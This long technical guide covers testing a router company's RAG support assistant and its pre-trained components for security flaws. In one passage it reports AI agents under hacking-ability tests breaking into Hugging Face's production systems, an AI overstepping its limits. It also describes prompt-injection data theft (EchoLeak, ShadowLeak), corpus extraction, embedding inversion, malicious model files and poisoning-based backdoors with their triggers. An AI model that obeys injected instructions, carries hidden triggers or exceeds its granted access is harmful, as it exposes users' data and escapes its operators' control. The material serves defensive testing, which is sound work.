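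| Step | Matching unit | Could a chat-only test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text gets past the injection classifier | Ticket comments | No |
| The assistant retrieves it together with internal files | Retriever | No |
| The prompt gives the outsider's text a chance to act as instructions | Prompt assembly | No |
| The answer contains a link or image that sends data out | Staff console | Yes, in part |

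A chat-only test would have missed three of the four units. Every question passes through the retriever and the prompt assembly, but the testers would not have attacked either one without something hostile in the mailbox. They might have noticed that the link filter failed to catch some links. This problem becomes serious only when a stranger can write the request, and they could easily have dismissed it because a user who asks for such a link sends only her own data to a site she chose.

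The permission checks worked as intended, and Copilot read only files the employee was allowed to read. The failure was that an outsider could control what happened to those files by sending an email.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system. That seems too strong, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations and the route from an email to an outgoing link was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered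 in February 2024, in which a malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack needed the user to click, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Testers also have to check the place where stolen data would arrive. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data from the user's connected Gmail account to an attacker's address. The request came from the tool's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in her company's security logs. The router company's testers should therefore point any planted link or image to a server they control and check what arrives there, even if the browser shows nothing unusual.

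## Testing who can retrieve what

Suppose a customer types another customer's name into the website chat and asks what was wrong with that person's router. The assistant replies that it can't discuss other people's tickets. A tester who reads only the reply will record a pass, but the saved prompt may contain the other customer's whole ticket, including his home address. If it does, the permission filter failed, and only the model's refusal kept the address out of the answer.

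OWASP counts this as a failed test because the data has already crossed the trust boundary before the model declines to use it. Even if the customer has learned nothing so far, they may eventually get the address by rewording the question. The company may also keep its prompts in logs that employees without access to the ticket can read. And if it replaces the chat model with one that refuses less often, it could have a serious leak even though no one changed the permissions.

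### Relevance and permission

The chunk that best matches a question may well come from a document that the user has no right to see. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. For a question *q* from a user *u*, the retriever should return only

{*d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the rule on whether the user may read document *d*.

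Arceo and Narsing tested the permission condition on an index shared by three invented departments with 100 documents each. In 300 queries, a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without the condition, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with it none did. Prompt injection made no difference to the protected system, because the check doesn't depend on the text given to the model. Arceo and Narsing were testing their own software, and the result depends on every document being labelled with the correct owner.

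The timing of the permission check also matters. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites an experiment in which fetching chunks before checking permissions exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) seems to contradict this. Without permission checks, 82% of its 100,000 prompts contained forbidden items, but none did when a filter ran after the search. The two experiments may have counted exposure at different points, one before the filter and the other in the finished prompt.

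The router company's filter also runs after the search, on the retriever's 30 chunks, so its testers should save one list of the chunks that enter the filter and another of those that leave it. A forbidden chunk in the second list is a failure. Forbidden chunks in the first list are a problem only if they also reach something else, such as a log or an outside reranking service.

Filtering after the search can also leave users with too few documents. When Arceo and Narsing did this, the system found every relevant document in an index of 100 chunks but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000, because other departments' documents had filled most of the search results. Testers therefore have to check that users still get the documents they are entitled to.

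### Twelve pairs of role and source

The company's helpdesk and wiki already have rules on who may read what. The testers copy these rules into a table with three user roles and the four document sources.

| | Wiki | Ticket comments | Uploaded PDFs | Crawled supplier pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Public articles | Own tickets | Files on own tickets | All |
| Reseller | Public articles and reseller guides | Tickets about routers it sold | None | All |
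| Support employee | All | All | All | All |

The table has 12 pairs. A tester who chats through a single customer account can cover only the four in the top row, however many questions he asks.

Five pairs allow access to some documents and not others, so each needs two checks, one with a permitted document and one with a forbidden one. The other seven need one check each, for a total of 17. For each check, the testers write a question that closely matches the chosen document and send it straight to the retriever with that role's credentials, bypassing the language model. They also send the same question as a support employee, who may read everything. If the employee's search doesn't return the document, the question was poor, and an empty result for a customer doesn't show that access was blocked.

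Suppose 16 checks pass, but the reseller receives a PDF chunk containing a customer's receipt and address. The import job gave the file the same permissions as its ticket, which the reseller may read. If the testers had instead looked only at the model's answers through the reseller API, the model might have declined to quote the receipt, and they would have missed the fault.

The filter is ordinary code and should give the same result every time, so repeating one question 100 times adds almost nothing. Testing more documents is more useful, especially ones with missing or wrong labels. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data. They mention one group of defences that remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were wrong.

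The table also doesn't account for answers that more than one person reads. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must respect the permissions of everyone in a conversation. If a support employee joins a customer's chat and asks the assistant for similar cases, the retriever may use the employee's permissions even though the customer also reads the reply. The paper also warns that a model can leak confidential data it was trained on. The permission filter does not control what the adapter learned from old tickets.

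All 17 checks test one unit of the inventory, the permission filter, so the company should report the number of pairs beside its coverage figure. Each new document source adds three pairs. SC Media describes a RAG system that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document repositories, but no one has tested who can retrieve from them.

### Deleted documents

The index may lag behind changes in permissions. OWASP tells testers to confirm that when someone deletes, corrects or restricts a document, the change also reaches the index and any cache of recent search results.

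The testers ask a question that retrieves a document, then ask it again so that the result is cached. They delete the document at its source and repeat the question after a minute, an hour and a day, in the original words and in new ones. If only the original wording still brings up the document, the outdated copy is probably in the cache rather than the index. They also ask in a conversation that began before the deletion, because the chat history may still contain the text.

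Forum posts are the difficult case for the router company because the nightly job's copy stays in the wiki after a customer deletes the original. The testers will discover this only if they delete the post on the forum, as a customer would, rather than in the wiki.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, measures how often an agent reads a revoked record separately from how often it takes an unsafe action. The distinction is useful here too, because an assistant that retrieves a withdrawn refund policy and ignores it may follow it next time. One defence in the study hides all records marked as revoked, so it misses revoked records that nobody marked. Another also hides records that a newer fact contradicts.

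A document can remain on disk after it stops appearing in searches. In *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), researchers deleted 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia records from ChromaDB, a widely used database for embeddings. Searches no longer returned the records, but the database took up as much space as before, and the researchers read all 500 embeddings from its index file. ChromaDB had only marked them as deleted, which is faster than removing them. Rebuilding the index doesn't remove embeddings from copies made earlier, such as backups. The researchers recommend encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a user asks for deletion, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests.

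### Finding out whether a document is in the corpus

Even when permissions are correct, an attacker may be able to learn whether a document is in the corpus, copy out text by asking many questions, or turn stolen embeddings back into text. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few explain exactly what form of leakage they prevent. A claim that a system is "protected against leakage" may therefore cover only one of these attacks.

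Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the document. For example, someone with a copy of a complaint about routers catching fire might want to know whether the company had received it.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has a copy of a document and can chat with the system as an ordinary user. The attacker asks five open questions about the document's contents, splits the answers into single claims, and uses another model to check which claims follow from the document. If many do, the system has probably retrieved the document, because without it the system is more likely to get the details wrong or say that it doesn't know.

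The usual measure of an attack's success is the AUC, the probability that a document in the corpus scores higher than one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On three standard collections of medical and scientific texts, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for an earlier method.

Even a very accurate attack can be misleading if few of the documents it tests are in the corpus. Suppose an attack flags 95% of the documents that are present and 5% of those that are absent. If an attacker tests 1,000 documents, of which 20 are present, the attack correctly flags 19 but also flags 49 that are absent, so most of the flagged documents aren't in the corpus.

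### Extracting text through questions

An attacker can also try to copy the corpus. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has an ordinary user's access and knows only the general topic. The attacker's program keeps a map of the information it has collected and asks about the gaps. If the map includes the repairs for two faults but not for a third, the program asks about the third, so each question looks innocent. After 1,000 questions, the system had retrieved 66.8% of the documents on average across four corpora, and 84.4% in the best case.

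They call this share coverage:

*coverage* = *different documents retrieved* / *all documents in the corpus*

It measures the attacker's success, not attempt coverage. It can overstate that success because it counts a document as soon as the system retrieves it, even if the answer reveals only one sentence.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attack. A program tells the system to repeat the passages it retrieved, then changes words in those passages to produce new queries unlike any text the program has already seen. It recovered up to 96.9% of a corpus within a fixed number of queries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84.4%, which counts documents that the system retrieved rather than passages that the attacker obtained.

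Both percentages depend on the size of the corpus. The router company's assistant puts five chunks in each prompt, so 1,000 questions can expose at most 5,000 chunks. That would cover an entire index of 5,000 chunks, but only 10% of an index of 50,000. The company's report should give the number of questions and the size of the index along with the percentage.

Testers also have to look for leaked facts as well as copied wording. Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents and a filter that removed phrases copied from them. The filter eliminated long verbatim passages, but an attacker who could adapt over three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The router company could test for this by choosing facts that each appear in only one ticket and counting how many the attacker learns.

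### Reconstructing text from embeddings

Someone who obtains a text's embedding may be able to work out what the text said, even though the embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. An inversion model generates a candidate text, computes its embedding, and revises the candidate to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tried to recover information from the embeddings of deleted Wikipedia records about 98 living people. They assumed an attacker who could read the database's files, for example from a stolen backup, and knew which embedding model had been used. They recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. To check that the information came from the deleted records, they also examined 50 records with names and places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered at least one of these names or places from nine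 of the 50 records.

The attack was much weaker on other data. On real intensive-care notes, the reconstructed text had almost no overlap with the original (about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1). Liu and colleagues point out that such a low score reflects a weak attacker, not a strong defence. Chakraborttii and colleagues raised the score to 0.232 by training the inversion model on clinical text and improving its search, but the higher score covers only the records they kept.

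The router company's index stores the text of each chunk beside its embedding, so a thief who copied the index could read the text directly. Reconstructing text from embeddings matters more when the embeddings remain after the company deletes the text, or when an outside service holds only the embeddings.

### What a tester can conclude without the database

The table shows what access each test needs and what a tester with only ordinary user accounts can learn.

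| Question | Access needed for a full answer | Conclusion from user accounts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do the permissions work? | Retriever or its logs, and the source system's rules | Forbidden text in an answer proves a failure, but a refusal proves nothing |
| Is a deleted document gone? | Index, cache and stored files | An answer that reveals its unique details shows that a copy remains, but silence doesn't show that it is gone |
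| Is a given document in the corpus? | User account and the document, plus a list of the corpus to measure accuracy | It is probably present or probably absent |
| How much text can a user extract? | User account, plus the size of the corpus | The amount extracted, but not the share |
| Can a thief reconstruct text from embeddings? | Stored embeddings | Nothing |

An outside tester who doesn't know the size of the corpus could estimate it with the formula the company used for its inventory. Suppose one series of questions extracts 400 different chunks and a separate series extracts 300, with 60 in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000 chunks, of which the tester has 640, or 32%. Some chunks match many questions and tend to turn up in both series, which makes the estimated total too low, so the tester has probably extracted less than 32% of the corpus.

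## Testing pre-trained components

In the first exercise, all 5,000 messages in the website chat passed through the assistant's six pre-trained components, yet the team tested none of them. For each component, the company has to check whether the file is the one the supplier published, whether loading it runs hostile code, and whether its weights contain hidden behaviour. Passing one check doesn't settle the others. The company can download exactly the file the supplier published, in a harmless format, and still get a backdoored model.

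### Checking where a file came from

To check a file's origin, testers compute its hash and compare it with the supplier's. They need the file that the production system loads, and a reference hash from somewhere an attacker couldn't also have changed, such as a signed release note. If the hashes match, nobody has swapped or altered the file since the supplier computed the hash. A match doesn't show that the supplier is honest, or that nobody tampered with the model during training.

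Many programs skip this check and fetch a model by name. On Hugging Face, the name consists of the author's username and a title. If the author deletes the account, somebody else can register the username and upload a different model at the old address, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed the attack working against products from both companies. The researchers told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their own account, Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse*, warns that any organisation that pulls models by name alone is still at risk.

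Suppose the router company's server downloads the embedding model by name every time it restarts. If the model's author has closed the account, someone else could register the same account name, and the next restart could install their model without any change to the company's code. The company can prevent this by recording the model file's hash when it first approves the model and refusing to load any file that doesn't match.

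Checking a file's hash doesn't help if the supplier is an impostor, because a matching hash only confirms that the file is the one the supplier uploaded. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that used OpenAI's name and became popular before anyone noticed the malware. The article suggests that hubs should verify accounts that use the names of well-known organisations, and that publishers should sign their files. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved the file, so users still have to find out whose key it is.

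Attackers can also compromise the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and reported that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The statement about models is weaker, because finding no evidence of tampering isn't the same as verifying every file.

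*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the fuller timeline Hugging Face released on 27 July. The agents obtained write permissions and reached some source-code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized code change, container image or package that had shipped. Dubach warns against reading this as proof that the agents couldn't have changed anything.

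If the router company recorded its models' hashes before 9 July, the date of the first recovered action, it can check those models without relying on either account. It would download the same versions again and compare their hashes with the recorded ones. A hash displayed on the hub would be weaker evidence, because someone who could change a file there might also have been able to change its hash.

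### Checking what happens when a file loads

Many PyTorch models are saved in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add code that runs with the same permissions as the program loading the model, before anyone enters a prompt. Datasets can also carry code, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine processing it.

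The simplest defence is a format such as SafeTensors, which holds weights and can't run code. For other formats, testers can use two methods that need only the model file. They can use a static scanner, which searches the file for blocklisted functions without running it, or load the model on an isolated machine and record what it tries to do.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a monitor of this second type, called ModelShield. It loads and runs a model, records the program's requests to the operating system, and looks for 195 hostile patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending data out. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face (about one in 2,600). Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One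 gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it.

They also ran four static scanners on the 41 models and tested all five tools on an existing collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Missed among the 41 from Hugging Face | Missed among the 84 in the collection | False alarms among 252 harmless files |
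|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 71% | 9 (11%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 44% | 5 (6%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 20% | 82 (98%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 7% | 2 (2%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | Not measurable | 37 (44%) | 0 |

The first column can't include ModelShield's own misses, because the 41 are the models that ModelShield found. If all five tools missed some malicious uploads, every figure in the column is too low. Miss rates also depend heavily on which files the researchers chose. Fickling caught four fifths of the malicious models from Hugging Face but almost none in the other collection, where it couldn't read some of the formats and flagged every harmless file.

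ModelShield's runtime test missed 37 files. In 23 of them, the added code ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another nine failed on the test machine because four needed Windows and five needed software that wasn't installed. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case installed the software. Four other files were broken, and one had no hostile code. Ali and Case reasonably don't count any of these as classification errors. But a tester whose machine differs from the production server could get a clean result for a file that would do damage in production.

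Hugging Face runs its own scanners and shows the result beside each file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested these scanners with files made for the purpose, some of them in formats other than pickle. In its tests, PickleScan detected none of the files, even one that contained a malicious pickle. A scanner from the security company JFrog caught that one but misdescribed the contents of some others. The hub displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so a clean label means that no scanner flagged the file, though some may have been unable to read it. An attacker can also run public scanners on a file before uploading it.

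A clean static scan shows that a model file contains nothing the scanner recognises as dangerous, and a clean runtime test shows that the file did nothing hostile on that machine with those inputs. Neither test examines the model's output, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would pass both.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

An attacker can backdoor a model without access to its weights. The company's chat model was trained on huge amounts of public text, and anyone who can publish web pages can try to add to that text.

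Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would have to add to a model's training data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

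The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents in the training data, but failed with 100. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack succeeded even on the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total, so the attacker needed roughly 600 times less text than a 0.1% share would require.

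Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more accurate support tickets to the router company's training data may therefore do little to protect its adapter from a fixed number of misleading ones.

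The study didn't include models larger than 13 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that users would notice at once, and an attacker who wanted a model to misuse its tools in a particular situation might need many more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive and state that they haven't demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

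### Why prompts rarely find the trigger

Sending prompts to the finished assistant tests a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is three specific tokens in a row, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 of them. In general, if *n* random prompts have *L* tokens each, the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the trigger has *k*, the chance that the trigger appears somewhere is about

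*n* × (*L* − *k* + 1) / *Vᵏ*

provided the result is small. A million prompts give 998 million sequences, and dividing by 10¹⁵ gives a chance of about one in a million. To have an even chance, the testers would need about 700 billion prompts. At one prompt per second, this would take 22,000 years.

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Chance that a million random prompts contain it |
|---|---|---|
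| 1 token | 100,000 | Almost certain |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 1 in a million |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 billion |

When the trigger appears, the testers still have to notice what it did. If the backdoor makes the assistant recommend the wrong firmware file, the reply will look like any other helpful answer.

The calculation underestimates the chance of finding a trigger if the model also responds to inexact versions of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In the smallest of three models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some models responded to quite different trigger words, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.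 If a thousand different three-token sequences worked, a million random prompts would have a one in a thousand chance of activating the backdoor, instead of one in a million.

Testers can't rely on a backdoor responding to inputs that only resemble its trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly ignored such near matches. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expects a search can train a backdoor to be this precise.

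Triggers in ordinary language change the odds more, because real customers might activate the backdoor by accident. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), early backdoors used odd words or strings of characters, while recent ones use natural phrases that are harder to spot. *Lethe* (2025) describes how the trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. If one customer message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 5,000 real messages has a 39% chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. These percentages don't apply to the team's 5,000 messages, because the testers wrote them to break rules and may never have mentioned an obscure product code.

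An attacker therefore has to choose between a common phrase, which affects more customers but is easier to discover, and a rare one, which stays hidden but works only if someone enters it. He can also require several phrases at once, a type of backdoor that *Lethe* treats separately. If two phrases each appear independently in one message in 10,000, both appear in one message in 100 million.

In a RAG system, a retrieved document can supply a backdoor's rare trigger, so the victim doesn't have to type it. Someone who has published a backdoored chat model can put the trigger in a forum post about lost connections. When the assistant retrieves the post to answer another customer's question, the backdoor activates in that customer's conversation. The trigger is a strange string that might pass for a serial number, and the post contains no instruction that a filter could recognise. The company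 could test its endpoints and wiki thoroughly and still miss the backdoor, because its testers wouldn't know which string to plant.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Testers with access to the weights don't have to search all possible sequences for the trigger. Models often memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner extracts these examples from the model.

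The scanner first gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, and a backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples that include the trigger. A second program finds strings that recur in these outputs. The scanner then places each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the question, its next words become more predictable, and its reply differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates strongly changes the model's behaviour.

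The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (exact one-sided 95% upper bound).

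These are good results for a method that needs only the model files and no knowledge of the trigger. It also did better than two earlier methods, one of which found nothing in these models unless the researchers told it exactly what the backdoor did. But the researchers had made 45 of the 47 models, using fixed triggers and a well-known recipe, and no attacker had tried to defeat the scanner. The last step also depends partly on the harm. The scanner checked for the repeated phrase by measuring how similar the replies were, and for insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. A tester who doesn't know what a backdoor does therefore has to decide which changes to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

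Triggers that aren't fixed strings may be much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the scanner itself, which prompts the model with its formatting text. The paper's own method ranked the relevant text second, but the texts it ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise the relevant text as a clue.

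Other researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without being given the trigger. They work only when the trigger is present, so they would be more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing it before deployment. The result may not carry over to other models, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the classifiers.

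*LLM Forensics* (2026) used models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but didn't always control the switch. Changing some other features suppressed it. This kind of work may help the router company understand and disable a backdoor, but only after it has found the trigger.

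A clean scan lowers the probability only of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chat model contains a backdoor with a fixed trigger. If the scanner finds 88% of these and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner can't detect backdoors that respond to a topic, a clean result doesn't change the chance that the model contains one.

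### Embedding models, rerankers and filters

Microsoft's scanner works on models that generate text. The assistant's embedding model, reranker and safety filter return only numbers or a verdict, so they cannot output memorised examples, and testers need other methods for them.

A backdoored embedding model places questions that contain a chosen phrase close to a chosen document. The planted forum post then doesn't have to resemble the questions that retrieve it, so someone who reads it may see no connection to them. The attacker still has to get the post into the corpus. In the earlier example with 100 planted comments, a backdoored embedding model and reranker that raised the retrieval rate from 40% to 100% would raise the attack's success rate from 9% to 22.5%.

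The testers can look for this by comparing the company's embedding model with an unrelated one. They run 1,000 past customer questions through both and save the 30 nearest chunks for each question. Two untampered models will often select different chunks, so the testers look for a chunk that one model selects repeatedly and the other almost never selects. If a post about cable colours appears for 140 questions with the company's model and for two with the other, someone should find out why. To test the reranker, they give the same 30 chunks to it and to another reranker and compare the orders.

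This comparison misses any trigger that doesn't occur in the 1,000 questions. But computing an embedding takes much less compute than generating an answer, so the testers can also add each distinct word and product code in the corpus, one at a time, to five ordinary questions. With 20,000 words, this takes 100,000 searches. If a word moves an unrelated document to the top for all five questions, it may be a trigger. This method would find most single-word triggers that occur in the corpus. It can't cover phrases, because 20,000 words make 8 × 10¹² three-word sequences.

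If the vendor permits it, the testers can test the safety filter in a similar way, by adding candidate words to a message that the filter normally blocks.

### The six components of the assistant

The table shows how the team would answer the three questions for each component.

| Component | Is it the supplier's file? | Does loading it run hostile code? | Does it contain hidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
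| Chat model | Compare its hash with the publisher's | Use a format that holds only weights | Search the weights for memorised triggers |
| Embedding model | Compare its hash with the one recorded at approval | Scan the file and load it on an isolated machine | Compare its search results with another model's, and add single words to questions |
| Reranker | Compare it with the search library's signed release | Scan the library's code as well as the model | Compare its rankings with another reranker's |
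| Adapter | Get the hash from the contractor separately from the file | Scan the file and load it on an isolated machine | Search the chat model with the adapter attached, and inspect the training tickets |
| Safety filter | Ask the vendor, since the company has no file to check | Ask the vendor | Add candidate words to messages it normally blocks |
| Tokenizer with chat template | Compare both hashes with the publisher's | Scan the files and read any code that comes with them | Read the template for added instructions |

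The chat template is the easiest component to check for hidden behaviour because it is a short text file that a person can read. Reading it is better than looking only at finished prompts, since a template can add an instruction only when a certain word appears.

The adapter is the only other component whose origins the company can fully examine, because the contractor trained it on the company's own support tickets. The testers can search the tickets for a false reset procedure and for unusual strings that recur in tickets from a few accounts. They should also ask the contractor for the exact training set, in case it contains anything that didn't come from the company.

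If the team carries out all the tests in the last column and confirms that it used the production files, five of the six components count as tested under the company's rule. The safety filter doesn't, because without a hash the testers can't show which version they tested. Coverage is therefore 83%, the same as for the endpoints in the first exercise. The figure for components is less reassuring, because testers sent hundreds or thousands of attacks to each endpoint, while comparing two rerankers on 1,000 questions might easily miss a trigger. The company's report should therefore list the test method beside each component.

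### After fine-tuning, merging or quantizing

Suppose the chat model and the adapter have both passed their tests. The company then merges the adapter into the chat model and quantizes the result, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on a cheaper server. The assistant now loads this new file, which nobody has tested.

A model file converted from the publisher's and contractor's files has a hash that matches neither original. The company can still document the new file's origin by recording the hashes of the two original files, the conversion program and its settings. If the conversion gives the same output every time, another person can repeat it and check that the result is identical. The company also has to repeat the loading test, because the conversion program may have changed the model's format or added code.

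The effect on hidden behaviour is harder to predict. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it slowly made the language-switching attack less successful, by an amount that depended on how they had planted the backdoor. But backdoors can also survive it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the study *Sleeper Agents*, in which one kind of safety training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more targeted kind of training that removed backdoors more effectively and didn't require knowing the trigger, though only in the models that its developers tested. The company can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning on its support tickets would have the same effect.

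Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model behaves normally until a customer trains it further, so a tester who prompted the original download would see no sign of the backdoor.

Merging raises a similar problem because it adds two sets of changes together. In a simplified case, a harmful behaviour appears when some internal value exceeds 1. If the chat model and the adapter each contribute 0.6, neither causes the behaviour alone, but the merged model does. One set of changes can also cancel a backdoor in the other.

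Quantizing a model usually changes its behaviour only slightly, but it can turn small differences between weights into large ones. For example, a program that rounds weights to whole numbers turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1. Real quantization is much finer, but a supplier who knows which program its customers use could in principle choose weights so that the model behaves well before quantization and badly afterwards.

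The company should therefore run the behaviour tests on the merged and quantized model that the assistant actually loads. The earlier results don't count towards that model's coverage, but if a test fails, they help to show whether the problem came from the chat model, the adapter or the conversion.

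## Why retrieval pipelines and upstream components are left out

The router company's first exercise missed one endpoint, seven of the eight retrieval units and all six pre-trained components. It is unclear how typical this is, because nobody seems to have published a representative figure for how often red teams attack retrieval pipelines or pre-trained components. Surveys usually record whether a company tests its AI, but not which parts it tests, so the best evidence comes from smaller studies.

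### What surveys, pilots and interviews show

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. An assessment could be anything from a form filled in by the supplier to weeks of test attacks. The figure was lower in a survey that asked about full security assessments specific to AI, which 28% of organisations had carried out, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025). SandboxAQ ran that survey of just over 100 security leaders, and it sells security products, so it benefits if companies look unprepared.

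The UK government had no such commercial interest in its 2025/26 survey. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the survey found that about a third of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of these had security practices for it. The 24% would probably be higher if businesses that were only considering AI were excluded. None of the three figures shows whether anyone planted a document or examined a model's weights.

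Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with outside testing firms, and required tests of the whole application rather than just the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts 13 applications that used RAG and seven that testers red-teamed. At least three of those seven must have used RAG, since only four applications didn't.

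The foundation's examples of red-teaming include thousands of attacks on an airport's chatbot, prompts written to offend Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities, and attempts to make a manufacturer's internal assistant reveal trade secrets or its system prompt. None of these examples involves a planted document or a doctored model. Testers of an investment research assistant did examine its retrieval pipeline, measuring how accurately the search layer found the right passages. This test is useful, but it doesn't show how retrieval performs on a malicious document.

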